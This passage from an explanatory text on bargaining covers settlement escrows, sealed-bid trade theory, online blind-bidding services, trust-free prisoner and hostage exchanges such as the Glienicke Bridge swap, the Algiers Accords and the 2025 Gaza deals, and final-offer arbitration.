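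|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 20% | 35 | 45 | 25 | 45 |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | 65 | 55 | 35 | 45 |
| 60 to 120 | 60% | 105 | 105 | 75 | 75 |
| All cases | 100% | 83 | 83 | 57 | 63 |

The defendant pays $10,000 more to the weakest fifth of plaintiffs. But when a case doesn't settle, he knows he faces a stronger one and raises his final offer from $30,000 to $50,000. The next fifth accept it, which saves him $10,000 on each of their cases. He breaks even, and the plaintiffs get all the savings in legal costs. If both sides instead expect an escrow price of $35,000, they share the savings. The defendant's average cost falls to $82,500 and the plaintiff's average result rises to $59,500.

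An escrow may also receive no offers, because neither side gains by making one if each expects the other to submit nothing serious. In the model, this leaves them no worse off than before.

### What the parties still learn from silence

When the agent announces that there is no settlement, a defendant who offered $45,000 learns that the plaintiff wanted more and raises his later offer, whereas a defendant who submitted no offer learns nothing. Plaintiffs therefore still gain something by holding out, so secrecy reduces the damaging inference without removing it.

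The protection is greater when the defendant also has private information. Gertner and Miller considered a plaintiff with low damages who would like to settle with a defendant who knows he is at fault. If she makes her demand openly but the defendant expects to win, he learns her demand and can bargain her down. In an escrow, a defendant who expects to win makes no serious offer, so he never learns what she demanded.

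Even suggesting an escrow can make a party's case look weak, because parties with weak cases gain most from using one. In the example, the plaintiffs with the lowest damages gain $20,000 each. Gertner and Miller therefore wanted courts to provide escrows automatically, so that nobody would have to ask. A party who didn't want to settle could submit an absurd figure or none. Gertner and Miller expected few people to file lawsuits just to extract an offer. They also thought an escrow was less likely to help when a plaintiff wants her case heard in court or a company wants to look tough to future claimants.

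Babcock and Landeo (2004), in *Settlement escrows*, tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants bargained as in Gertner and Miller's model, some with an escrow and some without. Ring (2012), in *A New System for Managing and Resolving Monetary Claims*, reported that those with an escrow settled 69 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those without. Ring also reported that the escrow group settled at an earlier stage more than twice as often and had 37 per cent lower litigation costs.

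Ring is a lawyer whose company offers a related escrow, so he has an interest in these figures. But Babcock and Landeo's own summary supports the main result. When one side had private information, settlement rates were significantly higher with an escrow, and outcomes came to a larger share of the true damages. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) explains that experiments of this type pay participants based on their performance and don't deceive them. But the experimenters supplied the escrow, so the results don't show whether opponents in a real lawsuit would agree to set one up.

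### Why people still shade their offers

Buyers and sellers can still misrepresent what they would accept when their offers are sealed. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

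Let v be what the object is worth to the buyer and c what it is worth to the seller. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both submitted their true values, a buyer with v = 0.8 would gain 0.16 on average. By bidding 0.53 instead, he would lose some trades but pay less in the rest, and his average gain would rise to 0.21. Economists call this shading, and the seller likewise gains from it by asking for more than c.

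Both sides shade, and each must allow for the other's shading. Chatterjee and Samuelson found that the following pair of rules is stable:

- The buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.
- The seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4.

To see why the buyer's rule works, suppose he bids slightly more than b. He would gain trades with sellers whose asking prices are just above b, each worth v − b to him, but the midpoint would rise by half the increase in every trade he would have made anyway. Under the seller's rule, asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, so the trades he would have made anyway are with sellers who ask between 1/4 and b. The gain and the loss balance when v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning gives the seller's rule.

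Suppose v = 0.8 and c = 0.2. The buyer bids about 0.617, the seller asks for about 0.383, and they trade at 0.5. Each gains 0.3. Now suppose v = 0.6 and c = 0.4. A trade at 0.5 would still benefit both, but the buyer bids 0.483 and the seller asks for 0.517, so they don't trade. Under the two rules together, the parties trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

Half of all possible pairs could gain from trade, but only 28 per cent of all pairs trade. The pairs that miss out on a gain are those with the least to gain, so the pairs that trade capture about 84 per cent of the total possible gain.

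### The limit on every bargaining rule

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or someone takes part despite expecting to lose. They assumed that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent, and that the ranges they are drawn from overlap, with every value in each range possible.

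The theorem covers open haggling as well as sealed offers, because any bargaining procedure can be replaced by one in which the parties report their values to a coordinator, who then makes the moves they would have made. A party that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also gain by changing its strategy in the original procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore had to examine only procedures in which honesty is each side's best choice.

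A coordinator can remove the incentive to lie, but doing so requires a subsidy. If the coordinator charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value, neither can get a better price by lying. But when v = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else must supply the missing 0.6. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the subsidy averages 1/6 across all pairs, including those that don't trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade with a smaller subsidy. They also proved that, without a subsidy, no procedure can capture more of the possible gains from trade than the 84 per cent that Chatterjee and Samuelson's bidders capture.

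Secrecy thus removes much of the fear of conceding first, but each side still has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

The theorem holds only when it is uncertain whether there is anything to gain from trade, as Figueroa (2026) noted in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*. If the buyer's value is certainly above 0.6 and the seller's certainly below 0.4, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that neither side minds risk. Garratt and Pycia showed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough. Gertner and Miller pointed out that the theorem does not strictly apply to lawsuits, because one side's information affects the other's valuation. But shading still pays in a settlement escrow, because a defendant who cuts his offer by $2,000 saves $1,000 if the offers still cross.

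The 84 per cent figure also depends on what the bidders expect of each other. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other stable pairs of bidding rules, some of which lead to no trade. For example, if the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks for 1, neither can gain by changing alone. People seem to do much better than this. Participants in the eight experiments in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* captured a large part of the possible gains and bid roughly as Chatterjee and Samuelson's rules predict.

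Sealing the offers doesn't stop a party from committing beforehand. Suppose both sides know that the buyer's value v is 0.8 and the seller's cost c is 0.2, and the seller publicly binds herself to ask for at least 0.75. The buyer's best sealed bid is then 0.75, which leaves him a gain of only 0.05. If he has also bound himself to bid no more than 0.25, their offers can't cross. A settlement escrow makes it safer to concede but doesn't remove the advantage of committing first.

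### Blind bidding online

Lawyers arrived at much the same device independently. In 1995 Charlie Brofman, a trial attorney, was negotiating an insurance claim in which the other side had demanded $1 million. Both lawyers knew the case was worth far less, but neither would name a realistic figure. They wrote their real limits on paper and gave them to a court clerk. The clerk was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other, and otherwise destroy the papers. The figures were less than $1,000 apart, and the lawyers split the difference.

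Brofman co-founded Cybersettle to do the same thing online, a method known as blind bidding. Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration* reported that more than 90,000 transactions had settled through the service, for a total of $600 million. Most were for less than $50,000, and the largest was for $12.5 million. About 60 per cent of the cases entered into the service settled within 60 days.

New York City began using Cybersettle in February 2004 for claims such as falls on pavements. Michael Aaronson, who ran the city's claims bureau, said officials had been reluctant to name their top figure before a lawsuit because it would become the starting point if the case went to court. Blind bids let them name it without that risk. In about 90 days the city settled 200 claims for an average of just over $11,000. Similar claims that went to litigation averaged about $27,500, and Aaronson counted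 the difference as savings. The difference probably overstates the savings, because claims that settle early may be weaker or simpler.

The early success didn't last. By April 2016, Cybersettle's website had shown only a maintenance notice for at least three months, according to the legal technology blog LawNext (2016). ClaimSettle, another service that split the difference between offers, had disappeared. LawNext reported no resounding success for any online system in the more complex disputes where people use lawyers. eBay's system was resolving more than 60 million disputes a year, but for people without lawyers. An undated SourceForge listing describes Cybersettle as an AI-enhanced bidding platform, so someone may have revived the name.

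We can infer little about Gertner and Miller's theory from these failures, because a company can fail for many reasons, but the failures do suggest that demand was limited. A lawyer who bills by the hour may not welcome a quick settlement, and an escrow that handles only money can't cover an apology or a change in a company's practices. Gertner and Miller suggested that the agent could set the other terms first and let the parties bid on a price for the whole package.

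Blind bidding is still used as one tool among several. ADR Forum's *Online Dispute Resolution* offers it alongside direct negotiation and help from a neutral person. Smartsettle ONE, another online service, lets each party place a visible bid and a secret one on a slider, and the case settles when the secret bids overlap. The lawyer Graham Ross told the Law Gazette that two parties had used it to settle a court claim of about £2,000 within an hour, after three months in the court process and a failed telephone mediation.

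Newer services also use AI to make the proposals. Adri, an AI mediator that Dyspute.ai relaunched in January 2026, gives both parties up to 15 proposals over seven days (LawNext, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, 2026). A party can accept a figure without having to suggest it. The parties can also send each other direct offers, but those reveal as much as any other open offer.

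### After a failed match

Designers differ on what the parties should learn when sealed offers don't cross, and on whether they may try again. Some have given up part of the secrecy from the outset. The Courthouse Steps, a service that LawNext (2005) described, emailed the other party that an offer had arrived, without disclosing the amount. The email helped bring that party into the process, but it revealed who had moved first.

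Repeated rounds create a larger problem. Suppose a plaintiff leaves a demand of $30,000 in the system and the defendant is willing to pay up to $50,000. If he offers his limit at once, they settle at $40,000. If he can try again after each failure, he learns from each one that her demand is higher than his last offer. He can then start low and raise his offer by $1,000 at a time until it reaches $30,000, saving $10,000. Foreseeing this, she will start with a much higher demand, and both sides will hold back their serious offers for later rounds.

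Gertner and Miller therefore recommended a single attempt unless the parties learn something new. They thought a second escrow could be useful after the two sides had exchanged evidence, for example, even though expecting it would make the first less effective. Cybersettle allowed three attempts per round and any number of rounds. Aaronson said the city often went to more rounds if it felt it was still getting a response, so the bids had become a way of testing the other side's position.

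Ring's system, from the company Fair Outcomes, deals with probing by changing the price rule. One party secretly commits to a figure, such as a demand for $30,000, for a fixed period. The other can submit and revise secret replies until the deadline. If a reply meets the figure, the case settles at $30,000 rather than at the midpoint between the two figures. A defendant who would pay $50,000 gains nothing by starting low, so he can state his limit.

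The first party still has a reason to ask too much, because her figure alone sets the price. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's setting, a seller with c = 0.2 would do best under this rule to ask for 0.6, and would miss every trade with a buyer whose value lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Ring expected another pressure to keep the first figure reasonable. After a failure, each party can obtain an affidavit that states its own figure and confirms that the other side missed the chance to settle for it. A party who made a moderate offer can then show a client or boss that the other side turned it down. But the affidavits also weaken the secrecy. If one party produces an affidavit and the other doesn't, people may suspect that the second made an unreasonable offer or none at all.

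| Design | What the parties learn if offers don't match | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Gertner and Miller's escrow | Only that there is no settlement | Ordinary bargaining and the lawsuit continue |
| Chatterjee and Samuelson's model | Only that there is no trade | The seller keeps the object |
| Cybersettle | That the bids have not crossed | More attempts, in any number of rounds |
| Fair Outcomes | Nothing about the other side's figure, though each can prove its own | The second party can revise its reply until the deadline |

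None of these systems imposes a deal after a failed match. In a lawsuit the fallback is a trial, which produces a result whether or not the parties agree, and final-offer arbitration also produces one. But a seller whose offer fails keeps the object, and any gain from the trade is lost unless the parties negotiate again.

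## How do enemies exchange prisoners without trusting each other?

Enemies who hold each other's people have no court to order an exchange or punish the side that breaks its word, unlike litigants, who can still get a verdict if their sealed offers don't cross. A captive is useful to a captor largely because the other side wants him back, so whichever side releases first loses its means of making the other deliver. Both sides may therefore keep prisoners they would gladly trade.

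Enemies have managed without trust by releasing prisoners at the same moment, by leaving money with an outsider until the captives are safe, and by trading large groups a few at a time.

### Two men on a bridge

In early 1962 the United States held Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy whom the FBI had caught in 1957. The Soviet Union held Francis Gary Powers, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane. East Germany held Frederic Pryor, an American student it had arrested the previous August. James Donovan, Abel's trial lawyer, went to East Berlin to negotiate. According to AwesomeStories, a history website, the Soviet side tried to offer another imprisoned American, Marvin Makinen, instead of Powers, and Donovan threatened to end the talks. The negotiators eventually agreed to exchange Abel for both Powers and Pryor.

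On the morning of 10 February, guards brought Powers and Abel to opposite ends of the Glienicke Bridge, which joined West Berlin to East Germany. Negotiators met in the middle, where a white line marked the border (Deseret News, 2025). Pryor was 12 miles away at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Berlin Wall. The Americans on the bridge were waiting for a two-way radio message confirming his release (AwesomeStories). The exchange on the bridge went ahead at 8:52 a.m., only after Pryor was free, according to the Arizona Daily Star's report at the time, *Russ Free U2 Pilot Powers In 'Swap' For Top Spy Abel*. Powers and Abel passed each other "with barely a nod" (CIA, *A Look Back … The Cold War*).

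So the communist side delivered Pryor before it had received anything. It could take that risk because it still held Powers, and the Americans could not get him without giving up Abel. On the bridge, neither side had to go first, because each could see the other's prisoner and hold its own man back until the other started walking. Computer scientists have proved that two parties who can only send each other messages cannot create a simultaneous exchange like this without outside help.

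### Seven aircraft in Ankara

The same method can work for a larger group if everyone comes to one place. On 1 August 2024 Turkey hosted an exchange of 26 people from prisons in the United States, Germany, Poland, Slovenia, Norway, Russia and Belarus. Turkey's intelligence agency had brought the parties together for talks in July, according to Duvar English's *Russia, Western countries organize major prisoner swap in Ankara*. Seven aircraft flew the prisoners in, and the handover took place on the airport tarmac. The Turkish Foreign Ministry (2024) announced that ten people, including two children, went to Russia, 13 to Germany and three to the United States.

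The airport served the same purpose as the bridge, with the advantage that neither Russia nor the Western countries controlled it. Turkish officials ran the security and logistics until the end. If a country had failed to bring its prisoners, the others would have found out before releasing theirs.

Including more countries also made possible a deal that two could not have made alone. Russia badly wanted Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for a murder in Berlin. The United States wanted Evan Gershkovich, a journalist imprisoned in Russia, but it could not release Krasikov itself, so Germany had to take part. But each country whose prisoners are essential can hold up the whole exchange, just as the last factory to sign can hold up the contract to clean up the lake.

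### Money in London for hostages in Tehran

Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets ten days later. By January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. Iran had reason to fear that it would release them and never get the money, while the Americans could fear paying and getting nobody back. An exchange on a bridge would not have worked, because Iran was delivering people and the United States was delivering bank deposits.

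Algeria mediated. Its officials worked separately with the Americans and the Iranians, whose representatives also signed the agreement separately, as the Stimson Center recounts. In the main text of the Algiers Accords, the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), Algeria declared what each government had promised and made the promises depend on each other.

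The United States first had to move Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, held in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the account held $7.955 billion in cash, securities and gold, Iran had to let the 52 hostages leave immediately. Algeria would then certify that they had left safely, and its central bank would tell the Bank of England to pay out. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) recorded that the United States transferred the assets to this account on 20 January 1981. The hostages flew out the same day.

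The Bank of England could easily check that the money had arrived, and Algeria could easily check that the hostages had left. The Bank held the money but had no say over when to release it.

Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If Iran cancelled, the money went back to the United States. If the United States cancelled, Iran still had those 72 hours to send the hostages home and collect the money. The United States therefore couldn't take the money back just as the plane was about to leave, and Iran couldn't leave it in London while raising its demands.

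Iran immediately received only about $2.87 billion, or 36 per cent, of the $7.955 billion. Of the rest, $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks that included American ones, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other debts to American banks.

The escrow also covered only part of the bargain. The United States had promised to lift trade sanctions, drop its case at the International Court of Justice and arrange the transfer of further Iranian deposits within six months. Most of this was due after the hostages had left, when Iran had nothing more to withhold. For these promises Iran relied on a new arbitration tribunal, whose awards it could enforce in the courts of any country. In 1986 it was pursuing a case there against the United States over the transferred assets.

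### Why smaller stages help, and why the last one is different

When each side holds many captives, enemies can exchange them in instalments, as Schelling suggested for the Red Cross pledge. Suppose sides A and B each hold 12 of the other's people. Each side gains 10 points for every one of its own people it gets back and loses 4 points of leverage for every captive it gives up. A complete exchange brings each side 12 × (10 − 4) = 72 points.

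In each stage, A releases its share of captives first, and B then releases the same number. B can cheat by keeping its share, which saves it 4 points per captive. A then stops releasing captives, so B loses the 6 points it would have gained from exchanging each remaining pair.

| Number of stages | Captives each side releases per stage | B's gain from cheating | B's loss if it cheats in the first stage | B's loss if it cheats in the last stage |
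|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 54 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 4 | 66 | 0 |

With four stages, B would be foolish to cheat in the first, because it would gain 12 points and lose 54. But in the last stage, it would gain 12 and lose nothing. If A foresees this, it won't release its last three captives. B then has nothing to lose by cheating in the third stage and will cheat there, so A will refuse that stage too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so two purely calculating enemies would never begin the exchange.

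B needs a reason outside the deal not to cheat, such as the prospect of later exchanges or an outsider who can punish B. In one big exchange, B must stand to lose more than 48 points outside the deal by cheating. With four stages, a loss of 12 is enough, and with twelve stages, 4 is enough. Smaller stages don't remove the temptation to cheat at the last stage, but they make it weak enough for fairly light outside pressure to prevent cheating.

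This assumes that all captives are equally valuable. If keeping each of the last three were worth 40 points to B, the outside cost would have to exceed 120, even if the earlier stages had gone smoothly. The model also leaves out the harm done by waiting. More stages mean more time in captivity and more chances for a quarrel, which is why the Stimson Center's account of the Iran crisis recommends releasing all hostages at once where possible.

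### Israel and Hamas, January to March 2025

The agreement that Israel and Hamas reached in January 2025 had three stages of 42 days each, with the United States, Egypt and Qatar as guarantors. The first stage consisted of small steps. According to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Hamas-Israel Hostage Release and Ceasefire Agreement* (2025), Hamas was to release three hostages on day 1, four on day 7 and three each week after that, which left 14 of the agreed 33 for the sixth week. Israel was to release Palestinian prisoners in return at each step and to pull back its troops on days 7 and 22.

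The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) moved people between the two sides. According to its *Israel and the occupied territories* (2025), it had no part in the negotiations, and the parties decided whom to release and when. Israel tested the remains of dead hostages itself.

These checks mattered in February, when Hamas handed over the body of an unidentified woman in place of a hostage's. It later delivered the right body, according to a student publication at Seton Hall University (2025). On 22 February Hamas released six living hostages, and Israel was due to free 620 prisoners just afterwards. Several hours late, vehicles apparently carrying the prisoners left Ofer prison, then turned round and went back in. Israel said it would not free them until the next hostage release was guaranteed and Hamas stopped holding "degrading" handover ceremonies, according to the Associated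 Press' *Israel delays release of Palestinian prisoners, citing ‘degrading’ handovers of hostages* (2025).

Israel was in the position of side B in the model: it had received its people but had not yet released the prisoners it owed. But Hamas still had four bodies that Israel wanted, and within five days the two sides had traded them for the delayed prisoners (Jones, 2025, *Final swap of Gaza truce deal sees return of 4 dead hostages*). Even then, Israel planned to hold 24 women and minors until its experts had identified the remains, an Israeli official told NPR (2025). The first stage returned 25 living hostages and eight bodies in exchange for nearly 1,800 prisoners.

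The second stage never started. Hamas was to give up the remaining living hostages, all men, in return for more prisoners, a full Israeli withdrawal and a permanent end to the war. The parties had agreed only to start talks on the terms by day 16, and Israel refused to hold those talks while Hamas still controlled Gaza, as Michigan Public's *Why did Israel resume the war in Gaza?* (2025) explains. Israel instead proposed that Hamas release half of the remaining hostages for a seven-week extension of the truce, but Hamas insisted on the original deal. Israel cut off supplies to Gaza and, on 18 March, resumed the war with air strikes that killed more than 400 people, while about 24 living hostages were still there.

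Each side blamed the other. Amos Harel, a columnist for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, wrote that Israel had knowingly violated the agreement. Israel and the United States blamed Hamas for refusing to release more hostages before talks on ending the war, but Arab News' *Why did Netanyahu end the Gaza ceasefire?* (2025) pointed out that the agreement had not required Hamas to do so.

The model helps to explain why the first stage survived its quarrels and the second did not begin. Small steps discourage cheating only if both sides want the next step. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted the hostages back but not a lasting peace that left Hamas in power. A minister whose support he needed had also threatened to leave the government if the second stage went ahead. The last hostages were Hamas's main protection against a renewed attack, so it would not trade them for a mere extension.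 Outside pressure was also weak. The guarantors had promised to "make every effort" to keep the talks going but faced no penalty if they failed, and one of them, the United States, supported Israel's return to war.

### All at once in October

The next agreement, in October 2025, dropped the weekly schedule. Israel's army would withdraw to an agreed line within 24 hours of the cabinet's approval. Hamas would then have 72 hours to return all 48 hostages, 20 of them living, and Israel would free prisoners "in parallel". The text, which appears in the Center for Israel Education's *Implementation Steps for President Trump's Proposal* (2025), also banned ceremonies and media coverage. Israel moved first but risked little, because it had promised to stay behind the line only as long as Hamas kept to the agreement.

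On 13 October Hamas released all 20 living hostages, and Israel released 1,968 detainees. The Red Cross interviewed every detainee before release and took 1,808 of them to Gaza and the West Bank, according to the ICRC's *Israel and the occupied territories*.

Hamas returned only four of the 28 bodies that day. Many people could see whether a living hostage had come home, but it was much harder to tell whether Hamas was hiding a body or couldn't find it. The agreement called for the two sides to share information through the mediators and the Red Cross. Israel responded to the delay by limiting aid through the Rafah crossing from Egypt, and the return of the bodies became another staged exchange. By early December, Hamas had returned all but one, and Israel had sent back the bodies of hundreds of Palestinians (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Israeli troops found the last body in a Gaza cemetery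 in January 2026, and Israel then agreed to reopen the Rafah crossing to travellers (NPR, *Israel finds the last hostage body in Gaza*, 2026).

The hardest part of the peace plan remained after the quick exchange of people. Hamas is to give up its weapons and Israel is to withdraw from Gaza, but neither wants to go first, and Hamas no longer has hostages to bargain with. In November 2026 the Board of Peace, which Donald Trump set up to oversee the plan, accused both sides of failing to meet their obligations and warned that the ceasefire could collapse (Goldberg 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace warns Gaza ceasefire could collapse, blames both sides*).

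### Russia and Ukraine keep trading

Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners throughout a war in which they agree on little else. In May 2025 they exchanged 1,000 people each over three days, in groups of 390, 307 and 303. In June 2026 they exchanged 160 prisoners each with help from the United Arab Emirates, their 76th exchange since 2022, according to Xinhua's *Russia, Ukraine swap 160 prisoners of war each* (2026). In August they exchanged only ten each. On 23 October, a day after another exchange, they exchanged 270 each at a border crossing in Belarus (The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Exchange 540 POWs* (2026)). Hatoum's *Russia and Ukraine agree to a large prisoner exchange as talks conclude* (2026) reported that in November they agreed on another large exchange at talks in Abu Dhabi that brought no breakthrough on ending the war.

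Neither side knows which of these exchanges will be the last, so they avoid the problem in the model, where both sides can see the last stage coming. Each side holds many captives and expects to take more, so a government that cheated in an exchange of 270 prisoners would endanger the return of all its people still held by the other side. This protection will weaken when the war ends, because there will be no later exchange to endanger. A government might still want to keep its word then, to preserve its relations with the mediator or to help settle other matters with its former enemy.

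### Hostages as security for a promise

Rulers once gave each other hostages as security for peace treaties. A king might send his son to live at a rival's court, knowing that the boy would suffer if his father broke the treaty. Schelling saw this custom as a way to make promises credible. Unlike a captured soldier, such a hostage goes to the other side by agreement and is meant to stay there while the promise lasts.

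The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to build special equipment for a customer who could cancel the order. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something valuable that it loses if it cancels. But the supplier may then be tempted to keep this "hostage" on a false pretext. Williamson advised choosing a hostage that is precious to the giver but of little use to the holder. The deposits in Bracht and Feltovich's experiment met this test, since nobody received the money a cheat forfeited.

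A single agreement can contain both arrangements. The Algiers Accords traded hostages for money and also set up a security account for American claims against Iran. Half of the later transfers from US banks went into this account until it reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. The account would close only when Iran had satisfied all the awards against it.

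Captives taken by force can also serve as security. Hamas's last hostages gave Israel a reason to keep talking, and the prisoners Israel withheld in February 2025 gave Hamas a reason to deliver the right bodies. But because neither side had handed these people over willingly, their captivity did not show good faith.

### The price of a prisoner

Even when a bridge or an escrow account makes the handover safe, the two sides still have to agree on how many prisoners each will get. Donovan secured two Americans for one Russian partly by threatening to go home with none. The January 2025 agreement specified 30 Palestinian prisoners for each civilian woman or child and 50 for each female soldier, including 30 serving life sentences. For nine sick or wounded hostages, Israel agreed to free 110 prisoners with life sentences. Under the agreement, these ratios would not be a basis for the second stage,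 so both sides were free to bargain over the numbers again.

Such bargaining can take far longer than the exchange. Israel had submitted the basic proposal on 27 May 2024, nearly eight months before it and Hamas reached a deal, and President Biden called the January deal "the exact framework" he had proposed in May (The Times of Israel's *Text of the hostage-ceasefire agreement reached between Israel and Hamas* (2025)). The method of exchange was available all that time, but the parties had not agreed on the remaining terms or on whether the war would end. Iran's parliament set out its conditions in November 1980, and Iran and the United States took another 11 weeks to reach a deal, on the last full day of Jimmy Carter's presidency.

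Russia and Ukraine have often avoided this contest by trading equal numbers. One for one is an obvious stopping point, like half the money in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment. This helps less when one side holds a few dozen people and the other thousands, or when a single prisoner, such as Krasikov, matters more than all the rest. Even with equal numbers, governments have to agree on which people to release.

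### Does an exchange encourage more hostage-taking?

In 2011 Israel freed 1,027 prisoners for one captured soldier, Gilad Shalit. One of them was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and planned the attack of October 2023, in which militants took 251 hostages. Israel re-arrested some of the freed prisoners and had to release 47 of them again under the January 2025 deal, according to Middle East Eye. Russia likewise gained someone to trade for Krasikov when it arrested Gershkovich. Critics of exchanges conclude that trading prisoners for captives encourages enemies to take more.

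Statistical work on terrorist kidnappings gives them some support. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. But Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, found no sign that kidnappers disproportionately took citizens of countries that made concessions. They also found that hostages from countries that refused were less likely to come home.

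Both findings can be true. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can reach, every payment encourages kidnapping in general, while one government's refusal to pay does little to protect its own citizens. The refusal then leaves the hostages much worse off, and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Neither study shows what happens between governments, which can choose whom to arrest and know whose citizens they are holding.

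The objection is weakest for soldiers captured in battle. Armies take prisoners whether or not they expect an exchange, and the alternative to capturing an enemy is often killing him. Ukrainian officials call their Russian prisoners an "exchange fund" and praise units that add to it. In battle, the incentive to take captives that critics worry about gives soldiers a reason to accept a surrender.

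## Does final-offer arbitration make both sides moderate?

Arbitration ends a dispute even when the parties can't agree. Each side presents its case to an arbitrator, whose decision binds them both. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any award. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged, a rule that is meant to keep both sides from exaggerating.

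### The chilling effect

Many American states forbid police officers to strike, so a police union and a town that can't agree on pay go to arbitration. Suppose the union asks for a rise of 8 per cent, the town offers 2, and both expect the arbitrator to split the difference at 5. If the union comes down to 6 and the talks still fail, it can expect only 4. Each point it concedes lowers the award it can expect by half a point. The town faces the same incentive in reverse, so both do best to take an extreme position and stay there. Critics call this the chilling effect of arbitration on negotiation. Litigants hold back offers for a similar reason, though in their case the opponent deliberately exploits a concession, while the arbitrator does so unintentionally.

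In *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, Bloom (1986) tested whether arbitrators split the difference by mailing summaries of four real police pay disputes to experienced arbitrators. Bloom kept the facts of each dispute the same but varied the two sides' final positions between arbitrators. In all four disputes, the average award rose when the positions were higher. Bloom concluded that arbitrators as a group tended to split the difference and made almost no systematic use of the facts. However, only 55 arbitrators returned a decision, and their awards varied a great deal, so each may have studied the facts carefully but weighed them differently.

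The economist Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 as an alternative to conventional arbitration, as Dworkin (1977) recounts in *Final Position Arbitration and Intertemporal Compromise*. The arbitrator must choose one side's offer, so a side that exaggerates may end up with its opponent's figure. Each side should therefore make its offer more reasonable to improve its chance of winning. Stevens also hoped the parties would want to avoid this all-or-nothing decision enough to settle, much as they do when facing a strike.

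Several American states adopted final-offer arbitration for public employees, and Australia chose it in 2021 for disputes between digital platforms and news publishers. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2025) quotes the head of Australia's competition regulator as saying that the method's main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated opening demands.

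### Why the two offers stay apart

Economists worked out only later what two calculating sides would offer. The standard analysis comes from Farber's *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (1980) and Brams and Merrill's *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983). In this analysis, the arbitrator has a preferred award in mind and chooses whichever offer is closer. The two sides don't know the preferred award, but they agree on how likely each possible value is. Let m be the median, so that the preferred award is equally likely to be above or below it. Let f(m) be the probability density at m, which is high when the likely values cluster tightly around the median. Assume each side cares only about the average result.

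Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, sets out the algebra, which is short. Suppose the union demands b, the employer offers a, and m lies halfway between them, so that each side wins half the time. If the union raises its demand by one small unit:

- It gains that unit in the half of cases that it wins, for an average gain of 1/2.
- The halfway point rises by half a unit, so the union now loses some cases that it would have won. The probability of such a case is f(m)/2, and each one costs the union b − a.

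The gain and the loss balance when b − a = 1/f(m). The employer's calculation gives the same gap, so the union demands m + 1/(2f(m)) and the employer offers m − 1/(2f(m)).

If the arbitrator's figure follows a normal distribution, the gap between the offers is about 2.5 standard deviations. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the union asks for about 112.5 and the employer offers about 87.5. Here is what the union can expect from three different demands if the employer offers 87.5.

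| Union's demand | Chance of winning | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 96.7 |
| 112.5 | 50% | 100 |
| 125 | 27% | 97.5 |

A union that asks for 100, the figure the arbitrator is most likely to think fair, wins nearly three times in four. But it gains so little from each win that it does worse on average than if it had asked for 112.5. Asking for too much also lowers its average result, so Stevens was right in the sense that his rule limits exaggeration, though it doesn't eliminate it.

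In about 79 per cent of cases, the award the arbitrator thinks fair lies between the two offers, so she must impose a more extreme one.

The gap between the offers shrinks as the parties get better at predicting the arbitrator. With a standard deviation of 20, the offers are 50 apart, and with a standard deviation of 2, they are 5 apart. If both sides could predict her exactly, as some AI agents might, they would make the same offer.

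Farber showed that uncertainty gives parties who dislike risk more reason to settle, but also pushes their final offers further apart if they don't settle. Farber also found that the side that dislikes risk more makes the more reasonable offer, and so is more likely to win.

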